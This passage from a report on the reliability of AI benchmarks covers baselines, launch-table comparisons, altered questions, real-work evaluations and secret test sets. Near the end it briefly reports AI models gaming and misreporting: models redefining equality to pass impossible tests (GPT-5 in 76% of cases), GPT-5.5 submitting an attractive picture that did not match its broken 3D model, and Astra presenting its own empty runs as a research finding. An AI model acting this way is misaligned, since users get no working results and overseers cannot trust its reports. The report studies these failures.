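| TabFact | Yes | 62.3 → 86.8 | 38.2 → 83.8 | 65.3 → 86.2 |
| TabMWP (school mathematics) | No | 66.9 → 71.2 | 54.4 → 72.9 | 76.1 → 74.8 |
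| TAT-QA (financial reports) | No | 18.0 → 5.6 | 14.3 → 9.9 | 13.0 → 18.3 |
| WikiTableQuestions | No | 27.9 → 23.8 | 19.4 → 6.7 | 29.7 → 46.3 |
| InfoTabs (Wikipedia fact boxes) | No | 42.8 → 27.7 | 21.4 → 15.0 | 62.3 → 54.3 |

After fine-tuning on TableLlama's training data, Mistral scored 70.6% on HiTab, beating the original TableLlama's record of 64.7%. A paper that reported only HiTab and TabFact could have claimed a new state of the art in table understanding. But the fine-tuning also cut Mistral's accuracy on financial reports by more than two thirds, though fine-tuning on the same data improved Phi's. The answers in the training data average about two words, so they may have taught Mistral to answer without working through the numbers. However, Mistral improved slightly on TabMWP, which also requires calculation.

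Some of the losses may instead be due to an unfamiliar table format. In a separate comparison with the original TableLlama, Deng and colleagues report 47.4% on WikiTableQuestions for the same fine-tuned Mistral that scores 23.8% in the table above. OLMo's two scores are 38.8% and 6.7%, while Phi's are almost equal. The main comparison used HTML tables, whereas TableLlama's training used Markdown, so Mistral and OLMo may have struggled with the HTML. Fine-tuning lowered Mistral's score by 4 points if the lower figure is used, but raised it by nearly 20 if the higher one is.

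### Weak baselines in reasoning research

Studies of reinforcement learning (RL) usually report how much training raised a model's score. If the researchers underestimated the starting score, part of the reported gain only corrects that error.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-shot RL paper. They compared each paper's starting scores with the model developer's figures or with standardised tests by other researchers. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores, and in several the model's score after RL was still below the other source's score for the model before RL. Possible reasons for the low starting scores include an unsuitable prompt format, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling settings and a length limit that cut off long answers. RL can teach a model to cope with such a setup, which raises its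 score without improving its mathematics.

*Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training and 70.8% after training with coin-flip rewards, a gain of 21.4 points. Chandak and colleagues cite a standardised starting score of about 64%, which would reduce the gain to about 7 points. But this calculation mixes two test setups, and the standardised one might also have produced a higher score after training. Measuring the gain properly would require testing the model before and after training in the same setup. The reported gains are therefore unreliable, although the training may still have improved the model.

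The standardised figure comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which collected the settings that developers of open reasoning models had used on AIME 2024, a competition test of only 30 questions. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the length limit is counted in word fragments.

| Model | Temperature | Length limit | Runs averaged |
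|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-1.5B | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |

To test how much such choices matter, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that initializes random sampling. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The researchers report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure probably describes the gap between the best and worst runs, because the score from 30 independent answers cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points.

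Even with a standard deviation of 6 points, a team that runs its model five times and publishes only the best result overstates its score by about 7 points on average. Reporting the mean avoids this, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the noise from random sampling to about a third, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions.

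Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on five different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. Some of the difference between clusters may be chance, since the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even on identical machines.

Much of the reported progress disappeared under equal settings. Several teams had used RL to improve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and their models scored well below the published results on AIME 2024. Their gains over the original model were within the variation between its individual runs. Gains that small can still be real, because an average over many runs is more precise than a single run, but Hochlehnert and colleagues also found few statistically significant gains. RL did more for models that had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning,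 in which a model imitates worked solutions, brought more consistent gains across benchmarks.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points to two more ways a comparison can be unequal. The trained model may get a larger budget than the baseline, such as more attempts per question. Training may also turn refusals into guesses. If a model that used to decline 10% of the questions now guesses at them with 20% success, its accuracy score rises by 2 points but doesn't show the 8-point rise in wrong answers.

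### Launch tables in 2026

The leading companies' launch announcements have similar problems. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models and published tables comparing them with rivals. On DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, the new models scored between 67.4% and 75.4%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced the sources of the numbers in these tables and concluded that they did not all come from the same experiment.

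Google said that most of its figures for rivals came from the rivals themselves. Meta took its DeepSWE comparison scores from a public leaderboard. In OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, whole rows of scores matched those in Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI had probably copied them. Marie does not object to reusing published scores, which can be fairer than testing a rival's model with unfamiliar software. But a company may give its own new model the latest harness and the highest reasoning effort, then compare the result with scores that rivals achieved with older harnesses or lower reasoning effort.

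Sometimes the companies published quite different scores for the same model on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 outscores Sol on AutomationBench in both Meta's and Anthropic's results. But comparing Meta's score for Sol with Anthropic's score for Opus 5 would put Sol almost 20 points ahead. Meta's scores for these two rival models are 23 and 27 points higher than Anthropic's, so the differences do not consistently favour the company publishing the results. They are more likely to come from different versions, tools or budgets than from deliberate understatement.

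On agent benchmarks, the harness (the software around the model) also determines how long the model can work, what it can do when a command fails and how much of its earlier work it can still see. Marie cites SWE-agent, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points by improving the harness. The four DeepSWE scores span only 8 points, so differences in harness alone could have produced their order.

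### Which benchmarks appear in the table

A developer who tests every model fairly can still choose which benchmarks to report. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues argued that the apparent ranking of methods can depend heavily on which tasks a research community uses, so a good method may lose because those tasks don't test its strengths.

Deng and colleagues' results are an example. The table shows Phi's scores after fine-tuning on each of the four training sets, with the best score for each benchmark in bold. In the last benchmark, the model has to find the column that contains a given value.

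| Training data | TabMWP | WikiTableQuestions | InfoTabs | Column finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableLlama | 74.8 | **46.3** | 54.3 | 36.5 |
| TableLLM | 81.2 | 37.7 | 44.6 | **49.5** |
| TableBench | **83.0** | 34.6 | 65.3 | 46.2 |
| Table-GPT | 76.8 | 30.0 | **67.0** | 45.2 |
| None | 76.1 | 29.7 | 62.3 | 43.4 |

Each of the four training sets comes first on one of the benchmarks shown, so the makers of any of them could truthfully report a win. These four benchmarks were chosen to show four different winners. There are 1,820 ways to choose four benchmarks out of 16, and a reader who sees only four can't tell what the results were on the other 12.

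Averaging all 16 would prevent this kind of choice, but someone would then have to decide which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each. A company that wants to analyse financial reports would do better to look at TAT-QA alone.

Developers can avoid outside comparison by building their own tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it built or checked the test. Keeping a test private prevents rivals from training on it, and the 4.6-point gain may be genuine. But outsiders cannot check the gain or find out how many other internal tests showed no gain.

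### Reporting rules and their cost

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard and every company's internal benchmark should have an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the questions and what they removed, list requirements that the tests check but the tasks do not mention, and report what the benchmark's makers did to prevent leaks. It would also state the remaining uncertainty and, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, give a second score for that part. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro fell short of this because OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task.

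An audit trail would help with faulty questions and contamination, but readers would still need to know how each company ran the test to understand why Opus 5 scores 26.9% in one table and 50.3% in another. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on whether they disclosed five kinds of information: the exact benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older, fixed benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what it cost to run a model. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone, so the exact averages are uncertain, but checking whether a paper reports a cost takes little judgment.

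Neither proposal reveals how many variants a developer tried. Publishing every private score, as Singh and colleagues request, would reveal this. Limiting developers to three variants would also help. If all variants are equally good, the best score among 27 is expected to exceed their true level by 2.0 standard errors through luck alone, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. But a limit on simultaneous tests would still let a developer try 27 variants over several months, and a developer could also choose among variants on a private copy of the site.

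Some of these rules take little effort to follow. Stating the temperature, length limit and harness version takes a few lines. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the models' answers to every question, which mostly requires storage and would let others run paired comparisons. Repeated runs of a small benchmark also require relatively few answers. Ten runs of AIME 2024 produce 300, fewer than a single run of MATH-500.

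Testing new training data on a second base model is more expensive. Deng and colleagues needed 443 GPU-hours to fine-tune Phi on TableLLM's data and 596 on TableLlama's. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, each extra model would cost about $900 to $1,200, which most research groups could afford.

Running agents repeatedly is expensive. Epoch AI's test on 68 Erdős conjectures allowed $300 per problem, so one run can cost up to $20,400 per system, and ten runs up to $204,000. Requiring ten runs of every system would exclude most universities. A cheaper rule would require papers to report the number of runs and the error bar, and to claim no lead smaller than the error bar.

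Audits take skilled labour. If three engineers each spend half an hour on each of 500 coding tasks, the review takes 750 hours, though everyone who uses the benchmark benefits. Publishing the audit trail also gives away information about the test. Developers can learn what a coding test checks from a list of its unstated requirements, and publishing every answer reveals the questions. Benchmark makers can accept this when the questions are already public, but a secret test would need an outside auditor who can inspect the questions without releasing them.

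## Which gains carry over to altered questions, harder tests and real work

A lead on a benchmark is evidence that a model is better at the wider task only if the questions represent that task, even when the lead is larger than chance would explain, the answer key is sound and the comparison is fair. Researchers test whether a lead carries over by changing the questions slightly, then substantially, and finally by giving models work that people are normally paid to do.

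### Altered questions

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One passage says that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The added sentence is irrelevant to the question but shares many of its words, and a leading system changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

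When a test added a sentence resembling the question to each SQuAD passage, the average F1 score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%. Human scores also fell, from about 93% to 80%, partly because the test counted the worst answer across several versions of the added sentence. Rankings changed near the top as well. A version of ReasoNet led on the original passages with 81.1% but fell to 39.4%, while Mnemonic Reader fell from 78.5% to 46.6%. The systems had evidently learned to look for the sentence that most resembled the question, which works on ordinary Wikipedia text. Scores and rankings could therefore stay almost the same on the new SQuAD test sets, which use ordinary passages, even if the systems didn't understand what they read.

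HotpotQA, a 2018 benchmark, had a similar weakness. Its questions were supposed to require "multi-hop" reasoning, which combines facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Suppose a question asks for the opening date of the stadium used by the team that signed a certain player. A reader should first find the team and then its stadium. But if only one of the ten paragraphs supplied gives a stadium's opening date, a model can copy that date without identifying the team. In 2019 Sewon Min and colleagues built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts from different paragraphs. It reached an F1 of 67%, close to the best multi-hop systems of the time. A higher HotpotQA score was therefore weak evidence of better multi-hop reasoning.

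*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers, producing 50 versions of a 100-question test. In a problem of this style, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. His total is 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190. Changing 44 to 31 and 58 to 67 makes the answer 160, but the method stays the same.

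Another variant adds an irrelevant remark, such as that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but some models subtracted those five and answered 185. The table shows results for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
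| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasized the variation between versions of the test. Gemma's best and worst scores, for example, were more than 12 points apart. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that chance can produce such variation. A model with an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly has a standard error of 4.1 points on a 100-question test. Across 50 such tests, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. Occasional slips could also explain why Gemma solved some problems with one set of numbers and failed them with another.

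The drop in scores from the original questions to the altered ones is better evidence, though it is also ambiguous. Gemma's original score is about 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the altered versions, and Phi's is about 1.7 above. Most of the 25 models did worse on the altered versions, but because they all answered the same 100 originals, every model would lose points if the new numbers made the arithmetic slightly harder. GPT-4o's score didn't drop, which is consistent with GSM1k, where the strongest models also showed little or no drop.

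The irrelevant remark lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15, compared with the versions that only had new names and numbers. Chance cannot explain these drops. Some of the loss may come from the convention that every number in a school problem matters, and people might also hesitate over the small kiwis. All four models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Their results show that a model can score 95% on GSM8K despite a serious weakness, but not that current models still have that weakness.

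### Keeping the order while losing the score

GPT-4o led Gemma in every column of the table, although both scores fell steeply in the last one. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Paul builds a theory on this difference between rankings and scores. Paul argues that a benchmark only has to be reliable to support a claim that one method ranks above another, meaning that repeating the measurement gives much the same order. It must also be valid to support a claim that a model has a capability, so that success extends to questions unlike those in the benchmark.

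This leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Rewording questions without changing their structure should preserve the ranking, while changing the structure should make scores collapse. Paul tested the first half on 264,761 paraphrased questions and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that keep their order, and D is the number that swap. Ten models form 45 pairs. If two pairs swap, τ is (43 − 2) / 45 = 0.91. Paul found values above 0.9 within each group of models, so very few pairs swapped.

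These rankings are far steadier than those Mizrahi and colleagues obtained by paraphrasing instructions, but their study tried each instruction on only 100 items. A larger test removes much of the noise, but it doesn't add models, and τ can be high because most models' scores are far apart, even if the top two swap places. Paraphrases of one question also share its subject and difficulty, so 250,000 paraphrases contain much less independent information than 250,000 separate questions.

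Paul reports that two models differed about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrases even though both scored 100%. The absolute difference could still be small. For example, if one model changed its answer to 1 question in 1,000 and the other to 40, the second would still answer 96% of questions consistently. A company that processes millions of documents might care about that difference, but a casual user would hardly notice it.

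*On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* draws a similar distinction and notes that rankings withstand flaws that affect every model alike. The distinction is useful as long as the ranking claim names the benchmark. "A beats B on SQuAD" needs only reliability, but "A is the better reader" also needs validity. XLNet ranked first on SQuAD every time researchers repeated the measurement, but only fifth on Amazon reviews. Likewise, a Mistral model fine-tuned on table data beat an earlier record on HiTab but got worse at financial reports. People choosing a model usually want to know which one will do better on their own material, so they need more than a reliable ranking.

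### Harder successors

Paul's evidence for the second half of the prediction comes from benchmarks that replaced easier ones. Between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the score fell from 93.9% to 77.8%, but the ranking stayed the same. The drop is weak evidence of lost skill because both tests contain many broken tasks. OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a score of 93.9% must include more than 50 passes on flawed problems. The 77.8% score on SWE-bench Pro is also higher than the share of its tasks that are sound.

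In the other example, scores fell much further, from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 uses static puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids show a rule that the solver has to apply to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Google announced the 84.6% score in February 2026 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower mode of its Gemini model, so the comparison may be between the best results on each test rather than two results for one system.

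A lower score on a harder test doesn't necessarily show that a skill failed to transfer. A student who gets 90% in school algebra and 20% in a university course may still know all of the algebra. Human scores can help distinguish a harder test from a failure to transfer. SQuAD systems lost 17 points on Amazon reviews while people lost only 3, so harder text alone could not explain the systems' drop. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all the games in the benchmark, so the near-zero score was evidence of a missing skill, probably exploration, which the static puzzles never required.

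The size of the drop from 84.6% to 0.37% means less, because the two percentages measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 scores how efficiently a player acts as well as whether it finishes, so a model that completes a game after much trial and error loses points for the wasted moves. Scores near zero also cannot rank models well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, which is not a good basis for choosing between them.

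The gap then closed within months. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games outside the public set, using two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
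|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Under the standard harness, it did better with no effort than with low effort. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which are kept for the next move. Lost memory caused much of the apparent lack of ability under the standard harness. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter better shows what a customer can get from Astra.

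To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Leading models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they had worked out the rules, although ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after models learned to finish the games.

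Astra's working notes suggest that it worked out its solutions. It recorded positions and plans in shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test that allowed it to run programs, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find a path, then added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen, which a model that merely remembered solutions would not need to do.

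Developers can practise on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which may account for part of the gain. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence. But by September 2026 Paul's two scores no longer described the leading models, so the failure of transfer they showed was not a lasting limit of language models.

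Models have improved similarly at another unfamiliar game. Epoch AI has them play a part of the board game *Earthborne Rangers* that takes an experienced person two to four hours. In early experiments, models scored well below an expert and did not improve with repeated play. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have played better than the median human on average, and sometimes as well as the best humans. The higher average does not show that models now learn from one game to the next, which was the original question.

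### New and unsolved mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a stronger test of the claim that models merely repeat what they have seen, because it sets six new problems each year for the world's best school students. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% in July 2026. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to NDTV.

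The systems could not have learned the answers in training, because nobody had published the problems. They could have practised on decades of earlier olympiads, as human contestants do, so the result shows transfer to new problems of the same kind. Six problems are a small sample, but each requires a full proof, and a model cannot produce six correct proofs by guessing.

Open problems are a stronger test, because no one has an answer that could leak. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has already helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a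 computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs.

Contamination can still mislead here if a problem thought to be open has already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Finding a forgotten paper is useful but takes a different skill from finding a proof. A literature search can usually show which of the two a model has done, and hundreds of results would be very hard to explain as overlooked papers.

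A model may also solve an open problem by combining known techniques in a new way. The result is still equally good evidence of transfer, since transfer means applying old methods to a new problem. Because the problem was open, the model could not have memorised the answer, even if it had memorised the methods used in the proof.

Selective reporting matters less for proofs than for benchmark scores. Leaving out failures cannot make a wrong proof correct, whereas reporting only the best score from 20 equally good models overstates that model's ability. Selective reporting of proofs can still mislead readers about how often a model succeeds. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Solutions or progress on 372 would be a success rate of about 9%, so someone who saw only the successes would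 greatly overestimate the chance of solving the next problem.

### From checkable answers to open-ended work

Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI because computers can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 9% of attempts, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts is correct is 85% (1 − 0.91²⁰), and if a computer can recognise a correct proof, nobody has to read the failures. If the task is to write a market analysis, a person has to read all 20 drafts and may not know which one is right. Checkable tasks also suit training by reinforcement learning, because a program can reward correct answers millions of times.

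Ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, however. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on a task with a measurable goal, and they still did badly. Agents had to invent a training technique for AI models that matched the gains from a recent human discovery they had not seen. They could run their own experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Testing each idea took an expensive experiment, so the agents could not try thousands and keep the best. These early results use only one human discovery as the standard, and a different one might have given a higher or lower figure.

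Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect from an employee. In the October 2026 round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

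A score of 65% does not mean that the models could do two thirds of the work. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), every one of these pieces of work would have been sent back for revision or rejected outright. The criteria that models meet may also be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. A human researcher who missed this error would have published a false result, even though most of the experiment was sound.

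The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style. But Hong and colleagues had removed a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test informative but lowers the average score, so 65% understates how much of Epoch's routine work AI can do.

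*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for a newer set of six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

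Models that tie on an index can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous versions of the two models. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and had a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The combined index doesn't show this difference, and an employer who needs a programmer should care little about the mathematics score.

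The 17-point gap is a reason not to rely on the index, but it is imprecise. If Fable's lead varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average lead on a set of 11 tasks, as many as in October's set, would have a standard error of 9 points, and a 17-point lead would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, whose taste in charts and articles affects the grades.

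GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on another test of professional work, GDPx, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported at the start of November that the best model scored only 12% when the test launched. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 overall but judged it poor at software engineering. Like claims about better reasoning, claims that a model is better at real work are therefore vague unless they specify the kind of work.

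Even staying within the same occupations may not preserve the order. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, covers tasks from 44 occupations, and the data company Mercor has written a private extension. Its leaderboard shows both scores for these five models:

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
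| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Fable 5 is last on the public tasks and first on the private ones. Of the ten possible pairs of models, six change order, so τ is (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2. Four of the public scores lie within 1.5 points of each other, so some swaps among those models are probably noise. Fable's rise is less likely to be noise, because it trailed the next-lowest model by 5.9 points on the public tasks. Other models may have had more practice on material like the public tasks, or the private set may test different skills. The lower scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Mercor also sells data and evaluations, so it benefits from showing that public tests are inadequate.

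Gains in AI ability have carried over to paid freelance work, but the best system still fails at most projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that clients had paid people to complete, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work instead. The best system's success rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

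Such work can be difficult to judge. For one design project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, malformed 3D model and an attractive picture of the room. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the picture did not show the 3D model. A judge who looked only at the picture could have accepted the job. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the files as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

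A model can even pass a programming test without doing the task. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes ImpossibleBench, which contains tests that can't be passed without cheating. For example, a test might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Some models passed by redefining "equals" so that every comparison was true. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. Such passes would count as successes on a leaderboard but are no use to a developer who wants working software.

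Reiter argues that researchers should measure what AI does for its users instead. In a 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues at the evaluation group METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, even though they believed the tools had sped them up. Benchmark scores would not have revealed this slowdown. But the tools dated from early 2025 and newer ones are far more capable, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to how AI affects developers today. Trials like this one measure usefulness directly, but they take months, and companies now replace their leading models faster than that.

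## Held-out and dynamic test sets as remedies

Benchmark makers can keep a test secret (a held-out test set) or keep replacing its questions (a dynamic test set) so that a model can't score well by recalling answers. Neither approach corrects errors in the answer key, enlarges a small sample or makes the questions typical of real work. Both also need money and staff for as long as the test is in use, whereas a public benchmark costs almost nothing once it is online.

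### Running a secret test

According to BIRD's website, developers submit their systems by email for scoring on the hidden test set and usually get a result within ten days. A team that waits for each result can therefore score about 36 versions a year on the test set, compared with thousands on the public development set.

Comparing the two scores shows whether all that tuning on the development set inflated results. HyperAI's *Text To Sql On Bird Big Bench For Large Scale* lists both for older systems, including these:

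| System | Public development set | Hidden test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT baseline | 37.22% | 39.30% | +2.08 |
| DAIL-SQL + GPT-4 | 54.76% | 57.41% | +2.65 |
| SENSE | 55.48% | 63.39% | +7.91 |
| PURPLE + GPT-4o | 62.97% | 64.51% | +1.54 |
| PURPLE + RED + GPT-4o | 68.12% | 70.21% | +2.09 |
| ExSL + granite-34b-code | 72.43% | 73.17% | +0.74 |

Every system scored higher on the hidden test set than on the development set. BIRD's creators supplied the ChatGPT baseline before anyone had competed on the benchmark, so its two-point rise suggests that the hidden set is slightly easier. ExSL's rise was 1.3 points smaller than the baseline's, which could reflect slight overfitting. It could also be chance, because with 1,534 development items and 1,789 test items, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. As on SQuAD, ordinary tuning seems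 to have caused little overfitting.

Microsoft researchers released MMLU-CF in 2024 as a contamination-free alternative to MMLU, with 10,000 public questions and 10,000 secret ones. They reworded questions, shuffled the options and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the secret half, about 15 points below its MMLU score. Some of that drop may come from harder questions rather than the loss of memorised answers. The public half also helps detect contamination, because a model that has memorised it should do noticeably better there than on the secret half.

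ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 fully private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the 2025 competition, entrants saw how they ranked on the semi-private tasks, but the private tasks decided the winners. Entries ran without internet access, and entrants had to hand over their solutions before learning their final scores, according to ARC Prize's rules. Entrants therefore could not use results on the private tasks to improve their entries.

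### How secret questions escape

Even when a test set is secret, its scores can reveal information about it. The Ladder limits how much a single overall score reveals, but Allouah and Duchi showed that scores for separate tasks can reveal much more.

Testing a commercial model can also expose hidden questions. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on their own servers, so a tester must send them the questions, and the company may store them. For example, a BIRD entry built on GPT-4 sends BIRD's hidden questions to OpenAI. ARC Prize calls its tasks for commercial models "semi-private" for this reason. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires model providers to agree not to retain the data and bars web search, since a model could include a secret task in a search query.

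In June 2026 this rule kept a leading model, Claude Fable 5, off the verified leaderboard. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic had begun keeping all prompts to its newest models for at least 30 days and no longer offered zero retention for them. Customers also objected to Anthropic's retention policy. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a system meant to give them the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

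*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI ran one DeepSeek model through Fireworks, another hosting company, for data security. But when Epoch AI tested three models that were then available only as web apps, it entered the secret Tier 4 problems by hand and let the models search the web. Looking up papers is a legitimate part of research mathematics, so a ban on searching would have changed the task. These tests sent the problem statements, though not the solutions, to three companies.

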